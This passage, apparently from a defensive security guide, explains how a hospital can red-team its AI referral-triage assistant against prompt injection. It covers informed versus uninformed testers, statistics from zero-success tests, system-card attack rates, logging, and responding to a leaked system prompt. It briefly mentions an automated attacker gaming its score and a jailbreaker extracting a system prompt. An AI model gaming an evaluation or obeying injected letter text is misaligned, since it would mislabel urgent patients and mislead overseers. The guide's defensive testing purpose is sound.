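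The November study also found that attackers did better when they kept updating a database of strategies from one case to the next. A defence that holds early in a test may therefore do worse later.

### Testing with and without disclosure

The hospital can measure how much of its security depends on secrecy by running the same test twice, once with attackers who know the defence and once with attackers who don't. Nasr and colleagues did this for MELON on Llama 3.3 70B. Their search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker wasn't told about MELON, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. The informed attacker found texts that took effect only during the run with the user's real request.

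Let B be the attack success rate with no defence, A₀ the rate when the attacker doesn't know the defence, and A₁ the rate when the attacker does. The share of the defence's protection that rests on secrecy is

(A₁ − A₀) / (B − A₀).

The numerator is adversarial utility, applied to the whole defence instead of an extracted prompt. For MELON, B was 100%. MELON stopped 24% of attacks by attackers who knew nothing about it and 5% of attacks by attackers who knew about it, so the share is (24 − 5) / 24, or 79%.

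The hospital can test its own system in this way, using a separate copy with invented patients.

1. Choose goals that an ordinary program can check, such as getting a routine letter labelled urgent or an urgent one labelled routine. Record plain lies about symptoms separately.
2. Divide the testers at random into two groups. Tell one group only what a referring clinic would know. Give the other the wrapper prompt, the cleaning programs, and the detectors with their thresholds.
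3. Give both groups the same letters, the same number of attempts and the same information about results. If the informed group also saw the scores, nobody could tell which advantage had helped. The ExtraHerO experiment had a similar flaw.
4. Let the testers revise their letters after each result, with several hundred attempts per goal. The search attack on AgentDojo usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but Gemini 4 Argon's results suggest that a larger budget can still matter.
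5. Score each letter several times with and without the hostile passage, since labels can vary by chance, and have a person read the apparent successes. One of the automated attackers in Nasr's study learned to raise its score without really breaking the defence, so the researchers checked every attack by hand.
6. Run a few thousand old letters through the system with the defences on and off. Count the urgent patients whose label drops, the letters that go to staff and any added delay.

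*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses a simpler version of this design for agents that browse the web. One attacker doesn't know the defence and always shows the same pop-up. The other revises its pop-up for each defence over up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defended agent. The comparison therefore measures the value of adapting with feedback, but doesn't isolate the value of secrecy.

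The final step matters as much as the attacks. A defence that sent every letter to staff would stop every attack, but it would also make the assistant useless. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing defences that check an agent's actions. The protocol measures the share of cases in which the system asks a person for approval, and it gives the attacker the policy that the checks enforce. Nasr's team left out CaMeL and similar designs because the team's attacks could not have succeeded in most of the scenarios. Those designs' resistance to a determined attacker is therefore less certain than that of the hospital's simple limits. The hospital can test its limits like any other software, for instance by requesting a seventh booking from a clinic that is allowed six.

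Small tests give only rough answers. Suppose each group attacks 60 letters, and the uninformed testers succeed with 12 and the informed testers with 30. The success rates are 20% and 50%. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 60 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.16,

so secrecy could be worth anything from 14 to 46 percentage points. Halving the margin would take 240 letters per group.

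The hospital should use the informed group's result to decide whether to use the system, because that is the rate it will face if the wrapper leaks. If 50% is unacceptable, the hospital has to improve defences other than secrecy. If the two groups do about equally well, the hospital gains little by hiding the wrapper and could publish more of it.

### What a test without successes proves

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

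(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If 300 test attempts all fail, the attack's true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A clinic that refers 40 patients a month could make 100 attempts in about ten weeks.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 100 further attempts at that rate |
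|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

With 10 hostile letters a day, the hospital can expect at most one successful attack a year only if no more than 0.027% of the letters succeed. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 11,000 failed attacks in a row. For an assistant that could copy every patient's records, the tolerable rate was about one in 360,000, and showing that would take more than a million. No hospital will run that many tests, which is another reason not to give the model access to the records.

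The attempts in a real test are rarely independent. Thirty rewordings of one trick tend to succeed or fail together. If a test has groups of m related attempts, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, a common approximation for the equivalent number of independent attempts is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Suppose the 300 attempts consist of 10 tricks with 30 rewordings each, and ρ is 0.3. They then provide about as much information as 31 independent attempts, and the true success rate could be around 9%.

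Even when the attempts are independent, the bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and a skilled attacker doesn't choose attacks at random from the tester's collection. The 15,000 failures against the output filter give a bound of 0.02% for that attacker, but this bound doesn't cover methods that attacker never tried.

### Reading developers' system cards

Model makers publish injection results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. A few of these results show how the success rate changes with the number of attempts.

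According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports attack success rates that vary by how the model is used. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

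Digital Applied (2026) reports, from the card for Claude Fable 5 published in June, that adaptive attacks on programming tasks had a success rate of 0.41% with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports, from OpenAI's update of 3 August, that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker but 3.77% of indirect ones.

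| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Programming, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Programming, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
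| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks on agents | Average per attempt | 3.77% |

Opus 4.6's results for the graphical interface also show that attempts are far from independent. If they were independent, a rate of 17.8% per attempt would reach 79% after eight attempts. Reaching 79% took 200 attempts, presumably because some scenarios were easy to break and almost nothing worked on others. The hospital therefore can't calculate the rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one, and has to measure it or find a card that reports it.

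A success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% were the share of individual attempts that succeed, and attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed within 200 attempts in 56% of scenarios. If it were the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds within 200 attempts, the model would be far safer. A hospital comparing models should ask each maker for both figures. It also shouldn't conclude from the table that Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable to attack than Opus 4.6 in programming tasks, because makers change the attacks they test with between cards.

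Anthropic's newer *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injections. The card for Fable 5.2 followed in November and has its own section on injection, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). None of these cards can replace the hospital's own test. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages apply to OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in real use. A model's maker also can't know what the hospital's wrapper says or what its booking program allows.

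### Logging, retesting and bounties

The hospital's results will go out of date. For each letter, the hospital should log the original file, the cleaned text, the versions of the model and the wrapper, the detectors' scores, the label and any booking. Staff can then search old letters for newly discovered attacks and correct the labels. The logs contain medical records, so the hospital should restrict access to them and delete them on a schedule.

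A fixed list of attacks is useful here because it only needs to show that something has changed. The hospital can run a few hundred known attacks and a few hundred honest letters every night. If more attacks get through than last week, or honest letters get different labels, the model's maker may have changed something. The hospital should also repeat the full test with informed testers whenever it adopts a new model, rewrites the wrapper or connects another tool.

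The Nevan tests showed that a new model isn't always better at protecting an old prompt. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the prompts of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found that Anthropic had rewritten its instructions on lists and formatting. He argues that developers have to adapt prompts to each model's quirks. A wrapper the hospital tuned for one model may likewise produce different labels on the next.

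Some attacks develop too slowly for an ordinary test to catch. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. At the hospital, the main attack of this kind is a clinic gradually learning the rules, so one tester should play a clinic, sending 40 invented letters a month and seeing only the appointment dates.

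A *bug bounty* pays outsiders who report weaknesses. The hospital could offer one on its separate copy. The $20,000 contest produced hundreds of working injections, so each discovery can cost little. But a vendor that sells the same assistant to fifty hospitals would attract more testers, and the hospital can ask the vendor to commit to a bounty in the contract.

### When the prompt leaks

A prompt can leak within hours of a launch. In November 2026, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny posted the full prompt of Anthropic's Claude Code on GitHub a little over two hours after Claude Fable 5.2 became available, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026). The text had 953,659 characters and described 128 tools. The system prompt that Anthropic itself published that day had 31,881 characters, about 3% as many.

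The hospital should therefore write its plan before a leak happens. Staff first check whether the leak is real by comparing the posted text with every version of the wrapper. A canary can show whose copy was leaked. Reports of a security failure are sometimes wrong or exaggerated. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic found that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only public information. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage for signs of successful attacks. The hospital can search its logs in the same way, though an attack that nobody recognised may not stand out.

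Next, the hospital replaces every password and access key the assistant's programs use, because an old version of the wrapper may have contained one. It does this without waiting for the investigation to finish. Staff should cancel the old credentials and check whether anyone has used them since the leak.

The hospital then treats the wrapper as public. If it has a recent test with informed testers, it knows roughly what success rate to expect. If not, it should run one immediately and meanwhile send more letters to staff by lowering the detector's threshold. Asking a website to remove the text may limit casual copying, but the hospital can't rely on this to make the prompt secret again.

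After a leak, it is worth replacing the wrapper's filter criteria, tool names and canaries, which the hospital can do within a day. It can then rescore its old letters to check that the labels stay the same. It has to keep the clinical thresholds. For rules that depend on a sender's word, the hospital can compare the letter with what staff find when the patient arrives, and look for clinics whose letters are often wrong.

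It can also watch for sudden changes in the letters. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 daily letters, or 200, normally report a temperature just above the threshold. Chance alone would typically move that count by about 14 in either direction, so 260 would be very unusual. A flu outbreak could produce the same rise, but then the temperatures that staff measure on arrival would rise too.

After a leak, the hospital should consider sending its clinical rules to every clinic. Clinics that have seen the rules can write better letters than those that haven't, so patients of the more scrupulous doctors may wait longer.
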